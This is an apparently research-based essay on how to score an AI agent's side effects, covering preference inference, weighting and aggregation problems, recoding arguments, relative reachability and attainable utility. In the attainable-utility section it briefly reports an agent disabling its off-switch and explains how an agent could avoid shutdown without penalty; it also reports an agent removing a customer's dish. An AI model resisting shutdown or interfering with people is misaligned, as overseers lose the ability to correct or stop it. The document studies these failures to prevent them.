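People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives. A fragile vase that is still whole after someone has been walking around it for months is evidence that she took care not to break it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turn this into a method for inferring weights. They assume that a person, Alice, values each state by a weighted sum of its features, and that she usually but not always chooses the actions that lead to the highest total. If θ stands for her weights and *s* for the state the robot finds, the method looks for the θ that maximizes

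*p*(*s* | θ) = Σ *p*(τ | θ),

where the sum runs over every history τ that ends in *s*. The robot then combines these weights with those for its task. They can be negative or positive, so unlike a distance they can penalize breaking a vase and reward mending one.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on small grids they designed to show its properties. The table compares it with following the task alone and with penalizing every departure from the features of the initial state.

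| Problem | Task alone | Penalty for any change | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a room without breaking a vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| The same, with a moving toy train to avoid | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Harvest apples without instructions | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Keep a train in batteries without instructions | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Avoid a vase that was never in Alice's way | fails | succeeds | fails |

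The robot that avoided all change immediately broke the toy train to keep it where it was, the kind of behaviour Amodei and colleagues had warned of.

In the last problem, no sensible route would have taken Alice past the vase, so finding it intact was no evidence of her wishes. The method gave the vase a weight near zero, and the robot broke it. So an inferred weight of zero can mean that a change is harmless or only that there was no evidence about it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and it left the vase alone.

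The inferred weights also depend on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. An overestimate still gives good results for things to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. It gives worse results for things to do, because picking only two apples in a hundred steps makes it look as if Alice didn't want apples much. The method also misses anything that people value but didn't bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere.

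An earlier method gave the robot a list of features and a complete account of how actions affect the world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models and could then reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator from a single state. This suggests the approach can work beyond small grids. But copying a skill is a different test from weighing side effects correctly, and a designer would find it harder to check a weight on a learned feature than one on "the vase is whole".

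### Can unlike changes be added up?

All of this assumes that there are correct weights to find. Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, argues that there is generally no good way to combine similarities in different respects into one overall similarity. Part of the argument adapts Arrow's theorem, a result about voting from around 1950. The theorem concerns methods that turn the voters' rankings of the options into one collective ranking. It sets four conditions:

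- If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- The method works for any combination of rankings.
- No single voter always gets her way.

With three or more options, no method meets all four. Morreau puts respects of similarity in the place of voters. Suppose that three outcomes, X, Y and Z, compare as follows with what the user intended:

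| Respect | Closest | Middle | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | X | Y | Z |
| Damage | Y | Z | X |
| Tidiness | Z | X | Y |

If outcome X is closer to the intent than Y in two respects out of three, Y is closer than Z in two, and Z is closer than X in two, then going by the majority gives a circular ordering. Ranking the respects by importance breaks the circle, but an outcome that is closer in the most important respect then counts as closer overall, no matter how much is wrong with it in the others.

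The theorem doesn't rule out counting or weighting true-or-false features. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains that the other conditions can sometimes be met together if only certain combinations of rankings can arise. A true-or-false feature sorts outcomes into just two classes, those that match the intended state and those that don't, so it can never rank X ahead of Y and Y ahead of Z. If there are at least three such features, counting satisfies the other three conditions, and so does a weighted sum in which no feature outweighs all the rest combined. The conditions conflict again when features have several grades, such as whole, chipped and shattered, and the scorer knows only the order of the grades.

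Meeting the conditions still doesn't determine the weights, and Morreau also argues that often nothing does. Suppose one person resembles you more than another does, and then gains a little weight. Morreau doubts there is even a rough answer to how much closer to yours that person's temperature would have to be to make up for it.

Kroedel and Huber agree that orderings alone are not enough, but think that numbers solve the problem. They represent the difference in each respect by a number and take a weighted sum. In their example, Alice has published a book and forty articles, Brenda has forty articles and no book, and Charlotte has a book and no articles. Brenda's record is more like Alice's than Charlotte's is. If Alice and Brenda had only two articles each, Charlotte's record would be more like Alice's. Both judgements hold if a book counts for as much as anything from 3 to 39 articles.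 Kroedel and Huber attribute the uncertainty within that range to ordinary vagueness, as with how few hairs make someone bald. They also think that rough rates of exchange exist in Morreau's case. If someone much hotter than you gains a kilogram, he needs to cool down only a little to make up for it, but if he gains a hundred, he needs to cool down vastly more.

Numbers help only if their sizes are comparable across respects. According to the encyclopedia, Amartya Sen found something similar about voters. Measuring how strongly each person prefers something doesn't avoid the impossibility unless one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's. Morreau proves the corresponding result for similarity. If each respect has its own arbitrary unit and zero point, rescaling can make the gap between two outcomes as large or small as anyone likes, so the numbers add nothing to the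 order. Kroedel and Huber's weights prevent this by fixing rates of exchange between respects, but whether such rates exist is the point in dispute.

Someone who uses weights to score agents must be willing to say, for example, that a broken vase is as bad as three and a third unlocked doors, and that this ratio holds whatever else has changed. Rough weights are often enough to rank two outcomes, but an average score over many tasks depends on their exact values.

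Morreau's doubts are less damaging to a score than to the philosophical theories they were aimed at. Whether you could have been taller than you are can't depend on made-up weights. But Morreau allows that people may sometimes invent rates of exchange to suit themselves, as when car enthusiasts decide how many original parts a rebuilt car needs to count as the one James Dean wrecked. A user can likewise decide how much her vase matters. The score then measures departures from her priorities, and another user's weights could reverse the ranking of the same outcomes.

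### Changes that are serious only together

A weighted sum fails when the harm of one change depends on another. Zhang and colleagues mention a user who doesn't mind if interior doors stay open as long as the exterior doors are closed. Suppose she keeps a cat in the kitchen. If only the kitchen door is open, the cat can wander into the hall, and if only the front door is open, it is still shut in the kitchen. If both are open, it can get out of the house.

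| Doors left open | Harm | Score with weights of 0 | Score with weights of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Front | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Both | 20 | 0 | 20 |

With weights of 0, the measure gives no penalty for the loss of the cat, and with weights of 10, it penalizes a robot for harmless changes. No weights fit all three rows, because two weights of 0 can't add up to 20.

The problem isn't confined to exact scores. Suppose the user would rather find the kitchen door open than the hall lamp off, and the front door open than the porch lamp off. Any weights that match both preferences must make two open doors better than two dark lamps. But the cat can escape when both doors are open, and she would much rather have dark lamps than lose the cat. A ranking of the features fails in the same way, because a designer could rewrite it as weights. The inclusion measure avoids this mistake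 only because it doesn't compare the doors with the lamps.

Asking about one feature at a time can hide the danger. The user might truthfully say, when asked about each of the two doors separately, that it may stay open. Zhang and colleagues assume for most of their paper that permissions are independent, and note that without this assumption the robot could, in the worst case, have to consider as many combinations as there are states.

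A designer can fix the sum by adding a weight for each pair of features that applies only when both have changed. In this example, each door would have a weight of 0 and the pair a weight of 20. The wet floor and its warning sign would need a negative pair weight, since the sign makes the floor less dangerous. But twenty features form 190 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and some harms need three changes at once. The designer can instead add a feature, "the cat can get out", which is true exactly when both doors are open, and give it a weight of 20. A plain sum then produces the right score in every row, even though the house and its possible outcomes are unchanged.

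## Testing whether the score depends on how the state is described

A designer who adds "the cat can get out" to the feature list changes the scores without changing the house. She can also change them by replacing one feature with another, which keeps the list the same length. The replacement is a recoding if the new features describe the same states, with exactly one new description for each old one. A measure passes the description test if recoding leaves its scores unchanged.

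Logicians more often ask the easier question of whether a method treats logically equivalent sentences alike. Any measure that compares states does, because equivalent sentences are true in the same states. Ginsberg and Smith's method, which worked with written sentences about the living room, did not. But a measure can treat equivalent sentences alike and still fail the description test, because rewording a sentence doesn't change the feature list.

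A ranking can also stay the same under recoding but change when a rule is restated, as Heyninck, Booth and colleagues found in *An Analysis of The Role of Syntax in Inductive Inference* (2025). One method they study for reasoning with rules of thumb, lexicographic inference, sorts the rules into levels and counts how many rules each state breaks at each level. Suppose one level has two rules: if the parcel has arrived, the door is locked, and if the parcel has arrived, the vase is whole. Outcome A (door unlocked) and outcome C (vase broken) break one rule each. If someone adds a third rule, "if the parcel has arrived, the parcel has arrived and the vase is whole", which only repeats the second, C breaks two rules and ranks below A. Recoding has no effect on this method, because a state breaks a translated rule exactly when it broke the original. Heyninck and colleagues repair the method by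 counting equivalent rules once.

### Recoding the lamp

In the parcel example, suppose a designer replaces "lamp on" with "match", which means that the lamp is on exactly when the door is locked. The new list is as informative as the old one, since "door locked" and "match" together determine whether the lamp is on. In the intended state, the door is locked and the lamp is on, so "match" is true.

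| Outcome | Old difference set | Old count | New difference set | New count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: door unlocked, lamp on | {door} | 1 | {door, match} | 2 |
| B: door unlocked, lamp off | {door, lamp} | 2 | {door} | 1 |
| C: vase broken | {vase} | 1 | {vase} | 1 |

Counting ranks A closer to intent than B with the old features, but ranks B closer with the new ones. Inclusion also reverses, which is more surprising because it ranks one outcome closer only when every choice of positive weights does. Every such choice favours A with the old features and B with the new ones. The all-or-nothing measure still gives each outcome a score of 1.

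A designer can't repair the weighted measure just by choosing new weights for the individual features. With the old weights of 3 for the door and 1 for the lamp, A scored 3, B scored 4 and a state with only the lamp off scored 1. Switching off the lamp alone now changes only "match", so "match" needs a weight of 1. B now differs only in the door, so the door needs a weight of 4. A then scores 5 instead of 3. The designer could restore the old scores by adding a weight of −2 that applies when both features change, but the measure would then no longer be a plain sum.

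### Miller's weather argument

The philosopher David Miller raised this problem in 1974 in a debate about scientific progress. Philosophers who think that science advances through a series of false theories must be able to say that one false theory is closer to the truth than another. Pavel Tichý and others proposed measuring closeness by what a theory gets right and wrong, which in the simplest cases means counting its errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on truthlikeness calls Miller's objection the most powerful and influential argument against the whole approach.

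Suppose the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Miller defines two new conditions. The weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot exactly when it is rainy, and "Arizonan" if it is hot exactly when it is windy. Both are true of the actual weather. Three false theories then compare as follows:

| Theory in the old terms | Errors | The same theory in the new terms | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | Not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
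| Not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | Not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | Not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best and worst theories have swapped places. Logic gives no grounds for dismissing this result by calling "Minnesotan" an artificial compound of simpler terms. Someone who grew up with the new terms could define "rainy" as "hot exactly when Minnesotan", and would find "rainy" just as artificial. In the same way, the lamp is on exactly when "door locked" and "match" are both true or both false.

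#### Some features are more natural

One reply is that only some features correspond to real divisions in the world, even though logic allows the others too. The encyclopedia suggests that a feature's role in causal relations might be evidence that it is genuine. This is a reason to prefer "lamp on" in an ordinary house, where a switch controls the lamp but the match can be changed only by working the lamp or the lock. But if someone has wired the lock so that unlocking the door turns off the lamp, "match" is the better guide to what the robot did, because a single action leads from the intended state to B, while reaching A takes a further action or a fault.

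A scorer may not know which features are natural. In the encyclopedia's weather example, learning that it is rainy seems to favour the first theory over the second, but only to someone who already knows that rain is one of the features to count. A scorer with evidence about which features are genuine can weight the possible distances by probability. For the house, let *p* be the probability that "lamp on" is the right feature and 1 − *p* the probability that "match" is. A's expected count is 2 − *p* and B's is 1 + *p*, so the scorer can rank A ahead without being certain which feature is right, as long as *p* is above one half.

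#### The two descriptions are not equivalent

Tichý instead denied that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. On this view, a possibility is partly defined by its neighbours. "Not hot, rainy, windy" differs from the truth in only one of the old basic terms, but its supposed translation differs in all three of the new ones, so the two can't be the same possibility. The drawback, according to the encyclopedia, is that researchers who use different basic terms may be unable to compare their theories at all.

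Raclavský develops a version of this reply in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated. A Farewell to Miller's Argument* and accuses Miller of equivocation. To count three errors in the new terms, Miller has to treat "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" as basic and unconnected with rain and wind. To translate between the vocabularies, he has to treat those words as defined from heat, rain and wind, but then he should translate a theory stated in the new terms back into the basic ones before counting its errors. Neither reading allows both the translation and the reversal. Raclavský concludes that closeness to the truth is always relative to a system of concepts, much as a measurement of length is meaningless without a unit.

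It is hard to deny that the two descriptions of outcome A are equivalent, because both describe the same unlocked door and lit lamp in the house, and one photograph would confirm either. A scorer could still accept Raclavský's conclusion and publish the feature list with every score. But the comparison with units is only partly reassuring, because changing the feature list can change which outcome ranks closer to the intent, whereas converting metres to feet keeps lengths in the same order.

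#### The purpose fixes the features

Because the score is supposed to reflect what a user wanted, a scorer can choose the list of features to fit the user's purpose, which someone looking for an objective measure of scientific progress can't do. Suppose the resident looks from her bedroom window to see whether the hall lamp is on, and takes a lit lamp to mean that the door is locked. Outcome A misleads her and B doesn't, so "match" belongs on the list. If she only wants light to read by, "lamp on" belongs there instead.

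The resident's purpose may not fully determine which features to count or how to weight them. If she wants to read and also relies on the signal, she cares about both features, and a list containing both would need weights. Another member of the household may use the lamp differently. The designer also has to choose the features before anyone knows the outcomes, since choosing them afterwards would let her reverse a ranking she dislikes.

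### Which recodings each measure survives

Not every recoding changes the result. In *Lost in Translation* (2011), Marquis and Schwind ask which methods of belief revision are robust under which kinds of translation, where a translation replaces each feature with a formula. They show that a rational revision operator may not be robust under even the most basic non-trivial kind. Operators based on the counting measure always withstand that kind, but they are less robust than operators based on the all-or-nothing measure.

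A weighted distance shows how an operator can satisfy the AGM postulates and still depend on what features are called. Suppose a reasoner gives the feature called "door" a weight of 3 and the one called "lamp" a weight of 1. She believes that the door is locked and the lamp is on, then hears that at least one of these is false, and concludes that the lamp is off. If someone swaps the two names but leaves the weights attached to the words, she concludes instead that the door is unlocked. Moving each weight along with its feature fixes this.

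Heyninck and colleagues take two classes of translation from a 2014 journal article in which Marquis and Schwind returned to the subject. In the narrower class, each old state matches exactly one new state, as in a recoding. Their example replaces a feature *b* with "*a* exactly when *b*", the same substitution used for the lamp. In the wider class, an old state may match several new ones, so a designer can divide the world more finely.

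#### Only the all-or-nothing measure survives them all

With *n* features there are 2ⁿ states, and any one-to-one rearrangement *f* of the states gives a recoding in which the new version of each feature is true in state *s* exactly when the old version is true in *f*(*s*). Suppose a measure *d* gives identical states a distance of 0 and is unchanged by every recoding, so that *d*(*f*(*s*), *f*(*t*)) = *d*(*s*, *t*) for every *f*. If *s* and *t* are different states, and so are *u* and *v*, then some rearrangement sends *s* to *u* and *t* to *v*, so *d*(*s*, *t*) = *d*(*u*, *v*). All pairs of different states are therefore equally far apart. Unless *d* is 0 everywhere, it is the all-or-nothing measure, up to the choice of unit.

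Ranking outcomes instead of scoring them doesn't remove the dependence on how states are described. If a measure ranks one unintended outcome ahead of another, a recoding could reverse their order by swapping the descriptions of those two states and leaving all others unchanged.

Suppose the intended state has the door locked, the lamp on and the vase whole. A designer could make outcome D, with the door unlocked, the lamp off and the vase broken, score better than a harmless outcome in which only the lamp is off. She redefines "door locked" and "vase whole" so that both are true in D and false when only the lamp is off, and keeps their usual meanings in all other states. D then differs from the intended state in one feature, and the harmless outcome differs in three. Nobody would choose these features, but a rule based only on the pattern of trues and falses cannot exclude them.

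#### The ugly duckling theorem

Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 that counting every property the states could have, which might seem fairer than choosing features, makes any two different states differ by the same amount. Logically, a property is just the set of states in which it is true, so the sixteen states of the house have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 properties. Any two different states *s* and *t* disagree on exactly half of them. Each property can be paired with the one that differs from it only in state *s*. The two properties in a pair have the same truth value in *t* and opposite values in *s*, so *s* and *t* disagree on exactly one of them.

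The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because, by this standard, a duckling resembles a swan as much as one swan resembles another. It also follows from the proof about recodings. A recoding only reorders the complete list of properties, so no recoding changes a count over the whole list, and the count must be a multiple of the all-or-nothing measure. Here each unintended state scores 32,768. Any measure that scores a broken vase differently from an unlocked door must therefore give some properties more weight than others. The four-feature list gives four properties a weight of 1 and the other 65,532 a weight of 0.

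#### Counting and inclusion survive the same recodings

Renaming features or negating them, for example by recording "door unlocked" instead of "door locked", changes neither the size of a difference set nor which difference sets contain which. If any state may serve as the reference state, no other recoding preserves the size of every difference set.

To prove this, suppose a recoding preserves every count. Two states that differ in one old feature must then differ in one new feature. From a state *s*, changing the lamp changes one new feature, *x*, and changing the door changes another, *y*. Changing both must give a state that differs from *s* and is one step from both "*s* with *x* changed" and "*s* with *y* changed". The only such state is *s* with both *x* and *y* changed, so changing the lamp changes *x* whether or not the door has changed. The same argument works for any two features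 from any starting state, so each old feature always corresponds to the same new one, either directly or negated.

No other recoding preserves inclusion, because inclusion determines the count. When every state is possible, the number of changes in an outcome equals the number of steps in the longest chain of ever smaller difference sets, from the outcome's own set down to the empty set. A recoding that preserves inclusion preserves the length of that chain, and so the count. Of the roughly 21 trillion recodings of the four-feature house, only 384 preserve inclusion, and the same 384 preserve the count.

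Counting has an advantage over inclusion if the reference state never changes, because its results stay the same under any recoding that only swaps outcomes with equal counts. Of the recodings that keep the description of the intended state the same, 414,720 leave counting's results unchanged, compared with only 24 for inclusion.

### Measuring lost options instead

The proof about recodings assumes that a measure can use only the two descriptions. A measure that also uses the effects of actions can distinguish outcomes without relying on the names of features. The broken vase differs from the unlocked door because nobody can undo the break, however the state is described. After the recoding, unlocking the door changes two features instead of one, but it still connects the same two states.

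#### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much harder an agent has made it to reach other states. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᴺ],

where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get from *x* to *y*, E is the average over chance events, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could behave. The discount γ is at most 1. If it equals 1, reachability is simply the highest probability of ever getting there. A smaller γ also penalizes delay.

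One could score an outcome by how hard it is to get back to the reference state, but every irreversible change then gets the maximum penalty. Breaking a hundred vases would be no worse than breaking one. Relative reachability instead looks at all the states. For an outcome *o* and a reference state *r*, it is

*d*(*r*, *o*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*r*; *s*) − *R*(*o*; *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over every state *s* in the set *S* of states. States that have become easier to reach don't reduce the total.

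Suppose that after the delivery the robot can lock or unlock the door, switch the lamp on or off, or break the vase, each in one step, and that it can't mend the vase. The parcel stays delivered, so there are eight states, all reachable from the intended one.

| Outcome | States still reachable | Score with γ = 1 | Score with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: door unlocked | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B: door unlocked, lamp off | 8 | 0 | 0.05 |
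| C: vase broken | 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The measure ranks the broken vase last without needing a weight for it, and recoding the lamp changes none of these scores. But it gives A and B the same score. With γ at 1, neither outcome makes any state unreachable. With γ at 0.9, A puts four states one step farther away and B puts two states two steps farther away, and the two losses happen to be equal. The measure also gives little or no penalty for a door that stays unlocked all night, since the robot could have locked it at any time.

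Krakovna and colleagues tested the measure on small grids. In one, the agent had to push a box out of its way. On the short route, it pushed the box into a corner for good. On a slightly longer route, it left the box where it could still move it. Scoring by how hard it was to return to the reference state failed with every reference state they tried, because even the longer route left the agent on the wrong side of the box and received the full penalty. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route every time.

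Relative reachability can replace a count of changed features, but somebody still has to choose the reference state, and that choice affects what agents do. When agents using this measure compared outcomes with the starting state, they took a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

#### Attainable utility

Reaching a particular state is only one thing an agent might want to do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in the agent's ability to pursue a list of other objectives. Each objective is a reward function *Rᵢ*, which assigns a number of points to what happens. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent can expect under *Rᵢ* if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then pursues *Rᵢ* as well as possible. The penalty for an action is

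Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The agent maximizes its task reward minus λ times this penalty, after dividing the penalty by Σ *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅) so that the units of the objectives don't matter. The designer chooses λ, and a larger value makes the agent more cautious.

The measure penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues illustrate the reason with an agent that expects its designers to switch it off. If only losses counted, the agent could avoid the shutdown without penalty, since staying on leaves it better able to pursue every objective on the list.

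Turner and colleagues tried the method in five small grid worlds, using objectives unrelated to side effects. Each objective gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. These values don't depend on the features used to describe a state, so describing the states differently doesn't change them unless someone draws new ones. Five random objectives were enough to produce cautious behaviour. The researchers take this as evidence that abilities tend to rise and fall together, so an agent that preserves its ability to do arbitrary things usually preserves its ability to do the right thing.

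The results also depended on details of the method. When λ was above 1, the agent never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and left the agent unable to pursue anything else. The version that learned without a model of its surroundings disabled its off-switch, because it compared each action with one step of doing nothing and the shutdown came too late for that comparison to fully capture it.

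*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three limitations of attainable utility: it requires computing the best possible result for every objective, offers no principled way to choose λ, and doesn't guarantee how often things go wrong. The paper replaces the *Q* values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ as the agent runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The value of this guarantee depends on how well someone has judged which outcomes are undesirable.

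#### What other agents can still do

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure the agent's own abilities, which may be a poor guide to everyone else's. In Klassen and McIlraith's example, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still use it but shorter agents can't. They therefore define side effects by what others can do once the robot has finished. A plan has a goal side effect if another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can no longer reach it by any means. It has a policy side effect if the other agent can no longer reach the goal by the method it was going to use. Someone who has to take a detour suffers a policy side effect but not a goal side effect.

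Their main example is the robot truck that leaks oil on its way to a factory. Animals can't enter any square it has contaminated. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean at most three squares.

| Plan for the truck | Features changed unnecessarily | Animals' goals blocked, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 17 | 3 |
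| Plan with the fewest changed features | 13 | 3 |
| Plan that blocks the fewest goals | not reported | 1 |

Minimizing the count led the truck to clean up some oil, but not where it would have helped an animal. One plan that blocks a single goal lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, though the raccoon has to change its planned route. That plan therefore has one goal side effect and two policy side effects.

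To find such plans, a program first completes the robot's task and saves the resulting state. It then has each other agent attempt each listed goal from that state, restores the saved state after each attempt, and adds a penalty for every failure. Planning took 14 to 97 seconds on the twelve test problems.

The wildlife example favours this approach more than the other problems did. In seven of the twelve problems, the ordinary plan blocked no goals. In ten, plans that minimized changed features blocked as few goals as the specialized plans. The two exceptions were the wildlife problem and a floor-tiling task. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues explain in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that robots in the floor-tiling task can't stand on a painted tile, so one badly placed tile can shut another robot out. Policy side effects were more common, and plans designed to avoid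 them had fewer than the ordinary plan in eight of the twelve problems.

*Empowerment* can measure other agents' abilities without listing their goals. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states, so an agent whose actions don't affect those states has none. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) observes that work on side effects has typically dealt with passive things, such as broken or unreachable objects, and uses losses of empowerment to measure harm to bystanders. But this measure may still depend on how the situation is described. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment is too sensitive to how one encodes the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues add that an agent's empowerment can stay the same when it loses one option and gains another, so a penalty for reducing empowerment could miss a broken vase.

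#### The list and the weights

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and attainable utility have the same general form,

*d*(*r*, *o*) = Σ *wₓ* *f*(*Vₓ*(*r*) − *Vₓ*(*o*)),

where *x* runs over a list of things that might be worth doing, *Vₓ* is how well the agent could do *x* from a given state, *wₓ* is a weight, and *f* determines whether gains count as well as losses. Feature names don't appear in the formula, but somebody still has to supply the list and the weights.

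With a list of all goals, some differences count more than others, unlike with a list of all properties. If a goal is any non-empty set of the eight states in which the parcel has arrived, there are 255 goals. If the robot has the same powers as above, outcomes A and B block none of them, while C blocks the 15 that require the vase to be whole.

Equal weights are still a choice, and an odd one, because they give a robot as much reason to preserve the option of breaking the vase as the option of keeping it whole. A robot that pours away spoiled milk also permanently closes off options, but nobody values them. Krakovna and colleagues note that people value some states much more than others and suggest learning the weights from human feedback. They also suggest a set of representative states, because comparing every pair of states is impractical outside small grids. The choice of those states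 can decide the score. With γ at 1, breaking the vase scores close to 1 if the vase is whole in nearly all of them, and close to 0 if it is broken in nearly all of them. The average also changes when a designer describes the vase as separate parts, because this adds states.

For goal side effects, Klassen and McIlraith suggest setting each weight to the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal. The plan with the lowest score is then least likely to get in that agent's way. Alternatively, the weights could reflect how important it is to leave others free to choose a goal, even one they will probably never pursue.

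Such a list can distort the score in the same way as a redundant rule. If each goal has a weight of 1 and only one, "put flowers in the vase", needs the vase, breaking the vase scores 1. Adding "put roses in the vase" and "put tulips in the vase" raises the score to 3 for the same breakage. Omitting a goal can do more damage, because an agent that protects only the listed goals has no reason to spare the others. Klassen and McIlraith warn that a robot might disturb its surroundings more to keep the listed goals achievable, and so make unlisted ones impossible.

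## Choosing how finely to divide the state

A designer can also change the scores by describing part of the house in more detail. Suppose she replaces "door locked" with three features: the bolt is out, the latch is closed, and the indicator on the lock is red. One turn of the key changes all three, so the house still has 16 possible states, although six features allow 64 descriptions.

| Outcome | Difference set | Count | Inclusion | Weight of 3 for each door feature | Weight of 3 divided among them |
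|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: door unlocked | {bolt, latch, indicator} | 3 | closer than B | 9 | 3 |
| B: door unlocked, lamp off | {bolt, latch, indicator, lamp} | 4 | farther than A | 10 | 4 |
| C: vase broken | {vase} | 1 | not comparable with A or B | 10 | 10 |

Counting used to rank the broken vase and the unlocked door equally, but now ranks the vase best. Inclusion gives the same results as before, because a difference set always contains either all three door features or none of them. If each feature keeps the door's old weight of 3, B ties with C. If they split that weight, the scores are 3, 4 and 10, as before. The all-or-nothing measure still gives every outcome a 1.

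Replacing a feature with *m* copies that always change together multiplies its contribution to the count by *m*. Counting is therefore a weighted measure whose weights depend on how much detail the designer has recorded. With ten copies of the vase, three of the door and one of the lamp, a plain count gives the same scores as the weighted measure in the parcel example. But copying can't put B ahead of A, because every copy that differs in A also differs in B.

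Some features have parts that can change separately. If the list records whether the vase's body, neck and handle are whole, "vase broken" covers seven states. A snapped handle counts as one change and a smashed vase as three, which is reasonable. But the smashed vase also counts three times as much as the unlocked door, only because the list doesn't divide the door into parts.

### Merging features

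Merging has the opposite effect. Suppose the designer replaces the door and the lamp with a single feature, "entrance in order", which is true when the door is locked and the lamp is on. A and B now have the same difference set, so they tie under every measure. A robot that has to unlock the door can then switch off the lamp without increasing the measured change.

The merged feature also works badly if the user wants something else. Suppose she wants the door unlocked and the lamp on so that a guest can come in. "Entrance in order" is then false in the reference state. It is also false if the robot leaves the door unlocked but the lamp off, or locks the door and switches off the lamp, so both mistakes score 0. This happens even under the all-or-nothing measure, which gives the same scores under every recoding but can't detect a difference that the list of features doesn't express.

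### Adding features to an inclusion comparison

Adding features can make two outcomes that were ranked by inclusion incomparable, but it can never reverse their ranking. Let *D*(*o*) be the difference set of an outcome *o* on the old list, and *D*⁺(*o*) its difference set on a longer list that keeps all the old features. Suppose *a* ranks closer than *b* by inclusion on the old list. Then some old feature *f* is in *D*(*b*) but not in *D*(*a*). Since *f* is still on the list, it is in *D*⁺(*b*) but not in *D*⁺(*a*), so *D*⁺(*b*) can't be a subset of *D*⁺(*a*). This rules out both a reversal and a tie. The two outcomes become incomparable if some new feature is in *D*⁺(*a*) but not in *D*⁺(*b*). Otherwise, the old ranking holds.

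Outcomes that were already incomparable stay that way, because each still has a change the other lacks. New rankings can arise only between outcomes that were tied. Counting changes, however, can reverse an existing ranking. For example, two new features that differ in A but not in B would raise A's count from 1 to 3 while B's stayed at 2.

The lamp recoding reversed an inclusion ranking, but it removed a feature as well as adding one. If the designer adds "match" and keeps "lamp on", the difference sets are {door, match} for A and {door, lamp} for B. Neither set contains the other, so neither outcome ranks ahead. B ranks ahead only when she also deletes "lamp on".

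Replacing a feature with its parts also removes the original feature, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose the vase's handle had already come off, and the user wanted the vase left as it was. One robot glues the handle back on. Another does the same, then drops the vase and cracks the body. If the list contains only "vase whole", only the first robot has changed a feature, so inclusion ranks the second closer to what the user wanted. If the list contains the three parts instead, the difference sets are {handle} and {handle, body}, so inclusion ranks the first closer. This reversal can't happen if the intended value of the old feature determines the value of every part, as it does when the vase is meant to be whole.

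### When almost nothing is comparable

The protection against reversal has a price, because every added feature is another chance for a ranking to lapse. The earlier figure of 0.6% for twenty features treats all pairs of outcomes as equally likely, which may be too gloomy, since real outcomes usually leave most features alone. Suppose instead that each added feature changes with probability *q*, independently in every outcome. A ranking lapses if a feature changes in the closer outcome but not in the farther one, which has probability *q*(1 − *q*). The chance that a ranking survives *m* added features is therefore

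(1 − *q*(1 − *q*))ᵐ.

When *q* is 5%, 38% of rankings survive twenty added features and fewer than 1% survive a hundred. When *q* is 1%, 37% survive a hundred and fewer than 1% survive five hundred.

The features responsible may be trivial. Suppose the list records wheel marks on each part of the rug. One robot only unlocks the door and leaves a mark on the left. Another unlocks the door, switches off the lamp, breaks the vase and leaves a mark on the right. Inclusion no longer ranks the first outcome closer. If every route through the house leaves its own marks, hardly any outcome is dominated, and a robot can pass the test whatever else it has done. A designer can leave wheel marks off the list, but that requires judging that they matter less than a vase.

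Such long lists could become common if programs learn planning models from data. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that a learned model may have a very large vocabulary that the person setting the goal has never looked through. They see an opportunity in this, because the planner could detect side effects that the person didn't think of. But if the planner simply minimized the number of changed features, the parts of the world that the learning program happened to describe in detail would count for more.

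### Positions and other features with many values

Even without learned models, the usual ways of writing planning problems give some changes more weight than others. In the truck example of Pozanco and colleagues, moving an object counts as two changes because each position has its own true-or-false feature. A broken vase counts as one change. The doubling is harmless in a problem where objects only change places, because it affects every change equally, but in a house with both parcels and vases, it makes moving a parcel as bad as breaking two vases.

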